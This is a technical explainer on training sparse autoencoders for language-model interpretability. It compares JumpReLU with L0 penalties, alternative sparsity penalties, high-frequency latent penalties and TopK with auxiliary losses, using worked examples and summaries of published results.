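In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the JumpReLU activation function directly and replace L1 with L0:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}(f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0, \qquad \|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_i H(\pi_i(x)-\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. Each active latent costs $\lambda$, whatever its strength.

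For an isolated feature of strength $g$, there are only two options worth considering. If the latent is active, it may as well have the correct activation, which leaves no error and costs $\lambda$. If it is off, the penalty is zero and the squared error is $g^2$. The latent should therefore be active when $g^2 > \lambda$, or $g > \sqrt{\lambda}$. This rule is hard thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the cutoff is 0.5, the same as for L1 with $\lambda = 1$:

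| True strength | Activation under L1 ($\lambda = 1$) | Activation under L0 ($\lambda = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Both penalties keep the same two latents active, but under L0 the only remaining error comes from the missing feature.

*AbsTopK* (2025) treats ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK as proximal operators. A proximal operator takes a number and returns the value that minimises the sum of a penalty and the squared distance from that number. An L1 penalty gives soft thresholding, which an SAE implements with a ReLU and a bias. An L0 penalty gives JumpReLU, and a strict limit on the number of active latents gives TopK. In this framework, an SAE's encoder performs the first step of an iterative algorithm for finding a sparse code, with learned weights to compensate for stopping after one step.

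Stopping early leaves errors when directions overlap. In the earlier example with three directions spaced evenly around a circle, two features of strength 1 each gave a pre-activation of 0.5. JumpReLU with a threshold below 0.5 would return 0.5 for both, because it leaves values above the threshold unchanged. So it removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes, but it doesn't correct errors from interference. The encoder has to learn weights that reduce those errors.

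### Why does the threshold have no gradient?

On a single token, a small change to the threshold usually has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero, as it is for L0. For example, if a latent has a pre-activation of 0.6, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the latent's pre-activations have a density of 0.08 there, meaning that a short interval of width $w$ near 0.4 contains a share $0.08w$ of all tokens. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 then turns the latent off on 0.0008 of the tokens, or 8 in 10,000. If the feature is isolated, each of these tokens gains about 0.16 in squared error ($0.4^2$) and saves 0.25 in penalty. The average loss changes by about

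$$0.0008 \times (0.16-0.25) = -0.000072.$$

Dividing by the change in the threshold gives a slope of −0.0072. The loss falls as the threshold rises, so training should raise it.

The general formula has the same parts:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

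$p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The expected value of $I_i$ is the average increase in squared error from turning the latent off on a token whose pre-activation is at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that turning it off removes. For an isolated feature, the error increases by $\theta_i^2$, so the slope is zero at $\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which matches the hard-thresholding rule.

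The formula also shows why latents need different thresholds even though they share one $\lambda$. Suppose a quarter of the tokens at a latent's threshold are false activations, caused by other features that the SAE already reconstructs correctly. Turning the latent off adds $\theta^2$ to the error on each genuine token and removes $\theta^2$ on each false one, so the average increase is $0.75\theta^2 - 0.25\theta^2 = 0.5\theta^2$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best threshold is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a latent with no false activations there. A latent with more interference should therefore learn a higher threshold.

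### Estimating the gradient

This slope depends on tokens whose pre-activation is exactly $\theta_i$. A batch almost never contains one, so during training the slope has to be estimated from tokens whose pre-activations are close to $\theta_i$. This method is called kernel density estimation, and it works much like reading the height of one bar in a histogram.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues build the estimate into training with straight-through estimators, which substitute made-up derivatives for the true ones in the gradient computation. The SAE's output still uses the exact jump.

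The made-up derivatives are zero unless the pre-activation lies in a window centred on the threshold $\theta$, whose width $\varepsilon$ is called the bandwidth. Inside the window, the derivative with respect to the threshold is $-1/\varepsilon$ for the step function in the penalty and $-\theta/\varepsilon$ for the activation function. These are the slopes we would get by spreading each function's jump (of height 1 and $\theta$ respectively) evenly across the window.

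When the training software applies the chain rule with these derivatives and averages over a batch of $N$ tokens, the threshold's gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{window}}\big(I_i(x)-\lambda\big),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens whose pre-activation falls in the window. This is a kernel density estimate of the slope in the previous formula. The made-up derivatives are therefore less arbitrary than those in ProLU, because together they approximate the true gradient of a definite quantity, the expected loss.

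Consider a single update on a batch of 1,000 tokens, with a threshold of 0.4, $\lambda = 0.25$ and a bandwidth of 0.1, so the window runs from 0.35 to 0.45. At the same density as before, we expect 8 tokens in the window. We assume that four have a pre-activation of 0.375 and four have 0.425, and that the feature is isolated, with a strength equal to the pre-activation.

- On the four lower tokens the latent is off, so the reconstruction is missing the full 0.375. This gives $I = 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.3$, and each token contributes $0.3 - 0.25 = 0.05$.
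- On the four higher tokens the latent is on and the reconstruction is exact. This gives $I = 0$, and each token contributes −0.25.

The contributions add up to −0.8, and the other 992 tokens contribute nothing. Dividing by $N\varepsilon = 100$ gives a gradient of −0.008, close to the exact −0.0072. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 1 the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.408.

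Real training takes much smaller steps and adjusts the logarithm of the threshold, which keeps the threshold positive. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero first. Otherwise, when a threshold is smaller than half the bandwidth, the window would extend below zero and include tokens that are irrelevant to choosing the threshold.

### How wide should the window be?

The estimate of −0.008 is slightly off because the window includes tokens that are not quite at the threshold. If pre-activations are spread evenly, a bandwidth of 0.1 would make the threshold in this example settle at about 0.513 instead of 0.5. A wider window would increase this bias.

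A narrower window gives a noisier estimate. With a bandwidth of 0.001, we would expect 0.08 tokens in the window per batch, so more than nine batches in ten would give the threshold no gradient. When a token did land there, it would count 100 times as much as in the worked example. The average over many batches would be nearly right, but individual updates would be erratic.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several window widths and settled on 0.001, with batches of 4,096 tokens. They also started every threshold at 0.001. Both settings of 0.001 are for activations with a mean squared length of 1. At that scale, 100 equally strong latents with orthogonal directions would each need an activation of 0.1 to make up a vector of length 1. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or bell-shaped one made little difference.

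This scaling also affects how large the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ should be. The cutoff for an isolated feature is $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so if we doubled all the activations, we would need to quadruple $\lambda$ to keep the same latents active.

In this version of the method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights get their gradients from the squared error alone, so the penalty does not push them to shrink activations. TopK training is similar in that the activation function enforces sparsity while the weights learn to reconstruct the input.

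### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at several levels of sparsity on three sites (the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output) in each of three layers (9, 20 and 31). Each SAE had 131,072 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. They measured the added loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, and used the fraction of variance unexplained as a second measure.

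At the same L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better than the Gated ones, and at least as well as the TopK ones, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because JumpReLU also takes less compute to train. It runs the decoder once per step, while the Gated loss runs it twice, and it doesn't have to sort the pre-activations as TopK does.

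The advantage over Gated SAEs must come from training, since a Gated SAE with tied weights can compute anything that a JumpReLU SAE can. Gated SAEs learn their thresholds through an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction, while JumpReLU SAEs use an estimate of the L0 gradient. Dead latents may also have hurt some of the Gated SAEs, because about 40% of the latents were dead at layer 20 with the original Gated loss. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the second version of Gated SAEs didn't need resets and still did no better.

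High-frequency latents also complicate the comparison. More latents were active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but they are active so often that each can contribute a lot to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing the loss to discourage such latents might bring JumpReLU's results back towards those of Gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's improvement over Gated SAEs comes from allowing a few latents to be active on much of the text.

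The small advantage over TopK is harder to interpret. It may arise because a JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones, whereas a TopK SAE uses the same number on every token. The experiment did not test this explanation.

All the results in the paper come from one language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that unpublished preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results. They also acknowledge that better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful for tasks such as tracing how a model reaches an answer.

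### Experience with other models and settings

Later projects have trained JumpReLU SAEs on several other models, but few repeat the original comparison. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models. It cites the earlier finding that JumpReLU slightly outperformed Gated and TopK SAEs, and the strong results of Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma models. This shows that researchers trust the method enough to build on it, but a new test against the alternatives would be stronger evidence that it performs better.

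*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 from three random starts. Their L0 averaged 57.0, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The fraction of variance unexplained, by the paper's own version of the measure, was 0.163 and varied by less than 0.001. In that setting, at least, learning the thresholds led to almost the same sparsity and fidelity every time.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that their starting threshold and bandwidth work reliably for other language models as long as the activations have the same scale. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, needed different values. It set both to 1.0, a thousand times the originals, though part of this increase may only reflect the scale of the data. With those settings, JumpReLU SAEs performed well and had few dead latents. If a threshold stays near 1,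 the window runs from about half the threshold to one and a half times it, so training seems to work even with a fairly biased gradient.

Thresholds can also adapt too slowly when the pre-activations change. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold and uses a loss that penalises the distance from a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, the SAEs had an L0 of only 122 and 203. According to the paper, noise pushed pre-activations below the threshold faster than training could lower it. At another noise level, L0 was 30% too high. TopK avoids this problem because it fixes the number of active latents. Ordinary SAE training adds no such noise, so these results mainly show what can happen under difficult conditions.

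*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post, says that most practitioners prefer BatchTopK to JumpReLU because it is much easier to train and they regard it as equally advanced. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch. The post recommends a revised way of training JumpReLU SAEs, which Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described in *Circuits Updates* in January 2025 and which replaces the L0 penalty with a tanh-based one. The method attracted little attention at first because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, but SAELens, a widely used software library for SAEs, now supports it. Conerly and colleagues ask readers to treat their update like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

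### What thresholds do SAEs learn?

For an isolated feature, a weaker penalty should lower the threshold and let more latents become active. But *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that trained JumpReLU SAEs with a higher L0 had higher thresholds. In BatchTopK SAEs, the threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected.

The encoder biases probably explain this, because they also rose with L0. A latent is active when $w\cdot x + b > \theta$, so $w\cdot x$ has to exceed $\theta - b$, and a learned threshold is hard to interpret without its bias. For example, if the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.5, this cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the latent is active more often.

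The thresholds also varied more from latent to latent at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that this is one reason JumpReLU SAEs seem to cope better than BatchTopK with a high L0. A shared cutoff can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Suppose interference reaches 0.3 for one latent and 0.8 for another, and genuine activations start just above those levels. A shared cutoff of 0.5 would miss weak activations of the first latent and let through false activations of the second, while separate thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 would avoid both errors. The greater variation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because JumpReLU training can also adjust the encoder biases in ways that BatchTopK training can't.

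## Which other sparsity penalties have been tried, and what do they fix?

Several groups have looked for a penalty that shrinks activations less than L1 does but, unlike L0, has a useful gradient. To see what such a penalty does, take an isolated feature of strength $g$ again and replace the L1 term with a general penalty $\phi(a)$:

$$(a-g)^2+\lambda\,\phi(a).$$

If the best activation is above zero, the slopes of the two terms cancel there, which gives

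$$a = g-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\phi'(a).$$

The shrinkage therefore depends on the penalty's slope at $a$, not its height. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere, while L0 is flat once the latent is on. A penalty that rises steeply near zero and then levels off should remove weak activations and leave strong ones almost unchanged.

One way to get this shape is to raise the activation to a power $p$ below 1, such as the square root ($p = 0.5$). Another is the tanh penalty, $(A/B)\tanh(Ba)$, which starts with slope $A$ and levels off at a height of $A/B$. The table compares them, with each penalty set so that features weaker than 0.5 switch off:

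| True strength | L1 ($\lambda=1$) | Tanh ($A=1$, $B=2$, $\lambda=1$) | Square root ($\lambda=0.385$) | $p=0.2$ ($\lambda=0.290$) | L0 ($\lambda=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

All the penalties except L1 nearly fix the strong feature. The tanh penalty barely helps the feature of strength 0.6 because its slope there is still close to that of L1. A larger $B$ would make the tanh penalty level off at a smaller activation.

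A penalty that flattens out at higher activations also lowers the loss when duplicate latents merge. The L1 penalty is the same for one latent with an activation of 2 as for two identical latents with activations of 1. A square-root penalty is 1.41 for the single latent and 2 for the pair.

### Getting stuck at zero

With L1, the loss for an isolated feature has a single minimum, which gradient descent on the activation reaches from any starting point. The square-root penalty can leave gradient descent at the worse of two minima. For the feature of strength 0.6 in the table, one minimum is at an activation of 0.46, with a loss of 0.28, and the other is at zero, with a loss of 0.36. The loss peaks between them, at an activation of about 0.028. Gradient descent takes an activation that starts below this peak to zero, even though the loss is lower at 0.46.

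This happens at any strength because a square root has infinite slope at zero. The hump moves closer to zero as the feature gets stronger (it is at about 0.002 for strength 2.0), so weak latents are the most likely to get trapped. The tanh penalty in the table avoids the trap for an isolated feature, but with $\lambda = 1$ a second minimum can appear once $AB$ exceeds about 2.6.

Training an SAE isn't a convex (bowl-shaped) problem even with L1, because the dictionary changes along with the activations, but these penalties add more places where training can get stuck.

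### Square roots

In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tested the square-root penalty on layer 3 of Pythia-70M's residual stream. They trained on 400 million tokens and did not reset dead latents. At the same L0, the square-root SAEs mostly did less damage to the model's predictions than L1 SAEs, but did worse around an L0 of 15.

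The reconstructions improved most noticeably in length, as we'd expect if the penalty shrinks strong activations less, but their direction improved too. In a small sample, the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

Taking the square root twice did worse than taking it once. The trap at zero may be part of the reason, though Riggs and Brinkmann didn't test this. They also suggest penalising $\sqrt{0.1a}$ to change which activations are penalised most. But this is about $0.32\sqrt{a}$, so it has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. A power penalty has no scale to adjust, unlike tanh, where $B$ sets the activation strength at which the penalty levels off.

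The square root also produced more latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. Anthropic had earlier found that such rare latents were usually uninterpretable, so part of the dictionary may have been wasted. Riggs and Brinkmann did not rate the latents, so it is unclear whether the better reconstructions came with less interpretable latents.

In a trained ReLU SAE, setting every activation below a fixed cutoff to zero halved L0 but raised the prediction loss by about 0.08 and also increased squared error. The higher prediction loss suggests that the weak activations were not just noise, since removing noise should not have made the predictions worse.

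### Starting with L1 and bending it

One way around the trap is to begin with L1 and change the penalty gradually. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, call this p-annealing. At training step $s$ the penalty is

$$\lambda_s\sum_i f_i^{\,p_s}.$$

They keep $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it steadily to 0.2. In early experiments, training had gotten stuck when $p$ was low from the start.

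Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so at each step $\lambda$ is multiplied by the ratio of the old penalty to the new one, measured on recent batches. This keeps the total penalty about the same while putting more of it on weak activations. For example, if two latents have activations of 0.1 and 1.5, the weak one accounts for 6% of the penalty at $p=1$ and 37% at $p=0.2$.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but they track the board internally, so the researchers could list in advance many features that a good SAE should find, such as a knight on a particular square. For each of these board properties, they found the latent that best detected it and computed its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for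 both false alarms and misses. They call the average of these scores "coverage".

P-annealing beat a constant L1 penalty on coverage and on the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. It was about as good as Gated SAEs on coverage and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount, but Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss in some chess runs.

So in this setting, better reconstruction did not come with worse latents. But the best chess SAE had a coverage score of only 0.48 on piece positions, while linear probes (simple classifiers trained separately for each property) scored 0.98. The researchers also chose the properties themselves, so an SAE could find good features that the score doesn't count. The experiment did not include TopK or JumpReLU.

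### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's first attempt with tanh, which Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues described in the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, was less successful. They chose tanh so that the penalty would push latents on the edge of activating towards zero as strongly as L1 does, but barely push strongly active ones. The resulting SAEs recovered more of the loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret.

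Jermyn and colleagues traced the problem to high-frequency latents. The tanh SAEs had many more of them than L1 SAEs, and some were active on over 10% of tokens. They tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and small changes to the SAE's design, but neither helped, and they put the method aside.

They considered the theory that L1 needs its penalty on strong activations to work properly. A latent that is active on every token with a strength of 10 incurs a penalty of 10 per token under L1 with $\lambda=1$, but only 0.5 under the tanh penalty in the table, so tanh would do little to discourage strong, high-frequency latents. But if this fully explained them, a heavy enough tanh penalty should have eliminated them, and it did not.

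Four months later, Anthropic was less sure that the method had failed. Its researchers compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ones. High-frequency latents did not seem to be a problem in a very sparse TopK SAE, with 20 active latents per token. In a TopK SAE with 100, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and looked largely uninterpretable. The comparison didn't include a tanh SAE, but the researchers concluded by analogy that the high-frequency latents in tanh SAEs might also have been less harmful than they had thought, at least when the SAEs were large and very sparse.

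The same comparison suggests that removing shrinkage doesn't always produce very frequent latents. At an L0 of about 37, the Gated SAE had 8 latents active on more than 1% of tokens, and the standard SAE had 13. A TopK SAE with 50 active latents had 261. Gated SAEs keep an L1 penalty on their gates, so strong gate pre-activations still cost more than weak ones, which fits the theory about L1. (At a lower cutoff of 0.1% of tokens, the Gated SAE had far more latents than the standard one, 4,998 against 360.)

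### Dead latents as a confounder

A penalty can also look good because of how the researcher handles dead latents. Farrell tried the penalty $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, which levels off much like tanh, on layer 1 of GPT-2. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its slope falls from 5 at zero to 0.04 at an activation of 2. One of the resulting SAEs had 6% lower L0 and 30% lower squared error than an existing SAE trained with an L1 penalty.

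But Farrell had also added a term that penalised latents for firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. Without it, half or more of the latents could die, and the squared error was a few times higher, much as with L1 alone. With the extra term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the squared error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high. Both parts seem to matter, so if a comparison changes both, we can't attribute the whole gain to the shape of the penalty.

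Farrell also compared the decoder directions of the new SAE with those of the L1 SAE. About 10% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some direction in the L1 SAE, and half had one above 0.69. Two SAEs trained with the new penalty matched each other about as well, so these figures don't show that the penalty changed which features the SAE learned.

### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

Conerly and colleagues returned to tanh in January 2025, this time joined to JumpReLU and with a remedy for dead latents built in. Their loss is

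$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\|d_i\|_2\big)+\lambda_P\sum_i\text{ReLU}(\theta_i-f_i)\,\|d_i\|_2,$$

with $c=4$. The decoder lengths are there for the same reason as in the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

At the recommended settings, the tanh term comes close to counting active latents. The suggested default for $\lambda_S$ is 20. For an isolated feature and a decoder direction of length 1, an L0 penalty of that size would give a cutoff of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. At an activation of 4.5, the input to tanh is 18, where the curve is practically flat. The penalty should therefore barely shrink features above the cutoff.

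Near zero, however, the slope is 80, which would keep almost any new latent from growing. The recipe increases $\lambda_S$ linearly from zero over all of training. Like p-annealing, this gives latents time to grow before the penalty becomes severe, though Conerly and colleagues don't give that as their reason.

The last term in the loss, which they call the pre-act loss, acts on latents that are off. In their formula, $f_i$ is zero for these latents, so the term equals the threshold times the length of the decoder direction. Training therefore lowers the threshold a little, which makes the latent more likely to fire. If the term uses the pre-activation instead of $f_i$, as its name suggests, it also pushes the encoder towards activating the latent. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 gets this push on the other 9,999, so the term's weight has to be tiny. They set $\lambda_P$ to 0.000003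 and say the term greatly helps reduce dead latents.

They also choose the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input, which they think is important for keeping latents alive. SAEs trained this way start very dense and become sparse.

The recipe also differs from the original JumpReLU method in how it estimates gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the estimates to train only the thresholds, whereas Conerly and colleagues use them to train all the weights. The newer recipe's window around the threshold has a width of 2. It scales activations to an average length of the square root of the number of dimensions, which for 4,096 dimensions is 64 times the scale in *Jumping Ahead*. After adjusting for scale, the window is still about 30 times as wide as the original, so its estimates should be steadier but more biased.

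Conerly and colleagues say they did not extensively test the recipe's parts separately. Their update also has no benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the high-frequency latents of 2024 came back.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in *Jumping Ahead* that their gradient estimates also let a researcher choose L0 directly, by penalising the distance from a target:

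$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2.$$

With a target of 50 active latents, tokens with 40 or 60 active latents both have a penalty of $0.04\lambda$. The penalty raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. Like plain L0, it causes no shrinkage.

Because the formula applies to each token separately, it also penalizes variation in L0 between tokens. With a target of 50, if half the tokens use 40 latents and half use 60, the average L0 is on target but the average penalty is still $0.04\lambda$. This may push a JumpReLU SAE towards using the same number of latents on every token, as TopK does. Applying the formula to the average L0 of a batch would avoid that.

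### Penalising high-frequency latents

An L0 penalty is the same for one latent that is active on half of all tokens as for 500 latents that are each active on 0.1%, because both add 0.5 to the average number of active latents per token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a term proportional to the square of each latent's firing frequency. A setting determines the frequency at which this term starts to dominate. If that frequency is 10%, the penalty for the single latent becomes about six times as large, while the total penalty for the 500 rare ones rises by only 1%.

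They kept the ordinary L0 term because a penalty on squared frequency alone would barely penalise very rare latents, so it would do little to make them fire less often. For a given average frequency, minimising the squared penalty is the same as minimising the variance in frequency across latents, so it would push them all towards the same frequency.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. At least on this layer, JumpReLU seems to keep most of its advantage over Gated SAEs without the high-frequency latents, which had been suspected of causing it.

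With the penalty, automated interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent fires, tended to be better than for standard JumpReLU, though Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. It might just split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret, which would hide the problem.

The high-frequency latents may also represent something real. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. SAEs trained from different random starts learned different high-frequency latents, but these spanned the same subspace, which would be hard to explain if they were only an accident of training.

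A reader raised a related objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind work that describes the penalty. If the latents are directions within a subspace that the model uses all the time, breaking them up could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The reader also found the penalty ad hoc, and the DeepMind team replied that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures what matters. The reader accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what matters.

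*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* allows some high-frequency latents from the start. It divides the latents into groups with target frequencies from 10% down to 0.01% and adjusts their biases during training instead of adding a sparsity penalty.

### Counting bits instead of latents

L0 also ignores the size of the dictionary. With a large enough dictionary, an SAE could store every activation vector as its own entry and use one latent each time, which would be perfectly sparse and explain nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging an SAE by its description length, the number of bits needed to send someone its latent activations. If $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ is the number of bits for each activation strength, this is at most roughly

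$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which latent is active. A published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, using 7 bits for each active latent's strength. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits but lose less information, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary, which has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. This looks like a mistake, because their formula gives 1,999 bits for specifying the entry plus 7 for its strength, or 2,006 in total. That is still more than 1,405, so their conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

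For a fixed dictionary size, this formula is just L0 times a constant, but it is useful for comparing SAEs of different sizes. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The wide, very sparse SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and the narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among trained SAEs, not as a training penalty. The result may not carry over to language models.

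A more exact version of the measure uses the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to record whether it is on. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both features are present lowers L0 to 0.19. But it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits (ignoring activation strengths), so the simpler dictionary is better by this measure. If the features nearly always occur together, the third latent shortens the description.

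The entropy version also conflicts with the penalty on high-frequency latents, because it can favor one frequent latent over many rare ones. Encoding whether a latent is on takes 1 bit per token if it fires on half of all tokens, while encoding this for 500 independent latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens takes 5.7 bits per token in total.

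## What happens when the number of active features is fixed in advance?

TopK does away with the sparsity penalty. The designer picks a number $k$, and on every token the SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error alone:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

Gao and colleagues adapted this from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in 2013.

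If the pre-activations equal the strengths of the same isolated features (0.3, 0.6 and 2.0), TopK with $k = 2$ returns 0, 0.6 and 2.0, as the L0 penalty did earlier. Training does not shift the two remaining values, because without a penalty the loss for a kept latent is lowest at the correct value. This is why refinement moved TopK activations in no consistent direction.

Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in case some of the $k$ largest pre-activations are negative, but with sensible values of $k$ they almost never are. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, ranks pre-activations by absolute size, so a ReLU can remove some of the selected latents. With pre-activations of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.6 and $k = 2$, that rule selects 2.0 and −1.5 and drops 0.6. A ReLU then sets the −1.5 to zero, leaving only one active latent.

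### Competition between latents

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent's own pre-activation determines whether it is active. With TopK, the other latents matter too. Here are three tokens with $k = 2$:

| Token | Pre-activations | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| First | A 0.3, B 0.6, C 2.0 | B, C |
| Second | B 0.6, C 2.0, D 1.0 | C, D |
| Third | A 0.05 (interference), C 2.0 | A, C |

B has the same pre-activation on the first two tokens but is active only on the first. On the third token, A is active although its feature is absent, because its pre-activation is still the second highest. TopK therefore works like a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token. The threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6 on the first token, between 0.6 and 1.0 on the second, and below 0.05 on the third. So if a latent is inactive, we can't conclude that its feature is absent.

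### Keeping latents alive

As with ReLU, a latent gets no gradient while it is inactive, so one that never ranks among the top $k$ stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and that two changes together prevented most of these deaths.

The first is to initialise each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, though training can then move them apart. Each latent therefore starts out most active on the inputs that its decoder direction can help reconstruct. This initialisation also reduced the squared error substantially.

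The second is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the SAE has failed to reconstruct. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the remaining error on a token. Among the dead latents, AuxK takes those with the largest pre-activations (typically 512) and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{e}$. The full loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

Suppose a token contains two features at right angles, with strengths 2.0 and 0.6, and the SAE has learned only the first. Then the reconstruction error $e$ has length 0.6 and points along the second feature, so the AuxK term pulls dead latents towards that direction. Once one of them ranks among the top $k$, the main loss trains it as well. The AuxK term adds only about 10% to the computation.

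With both changes, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead. In the 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which used an L1 penalty, about 65% were dead. The two SAEs differ in many ways besides their activation functions, but the result shows that very large SAEs can be trained without most of their latents dying.

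A latent can also be nearly dead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports that in Gao and colleagues' published SAEs, a latent's firing frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, except that the rarest latents fire less often than this curve predicts. The paper extends the auxiliary loss to latents in the rarest quarter that fire less than 60% as often as predicted. This should help keep them from dying, although some may represent features that really are that rare.

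### How well does TopK reconstruct?

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs on GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same as Gated. With 131,072 latents, it increased the model's loss less than all three did. Even at equal squared error, TopK degraded the model's predictions less, so its errors seem to lie in parts of the activations that have less effect on those predictions.

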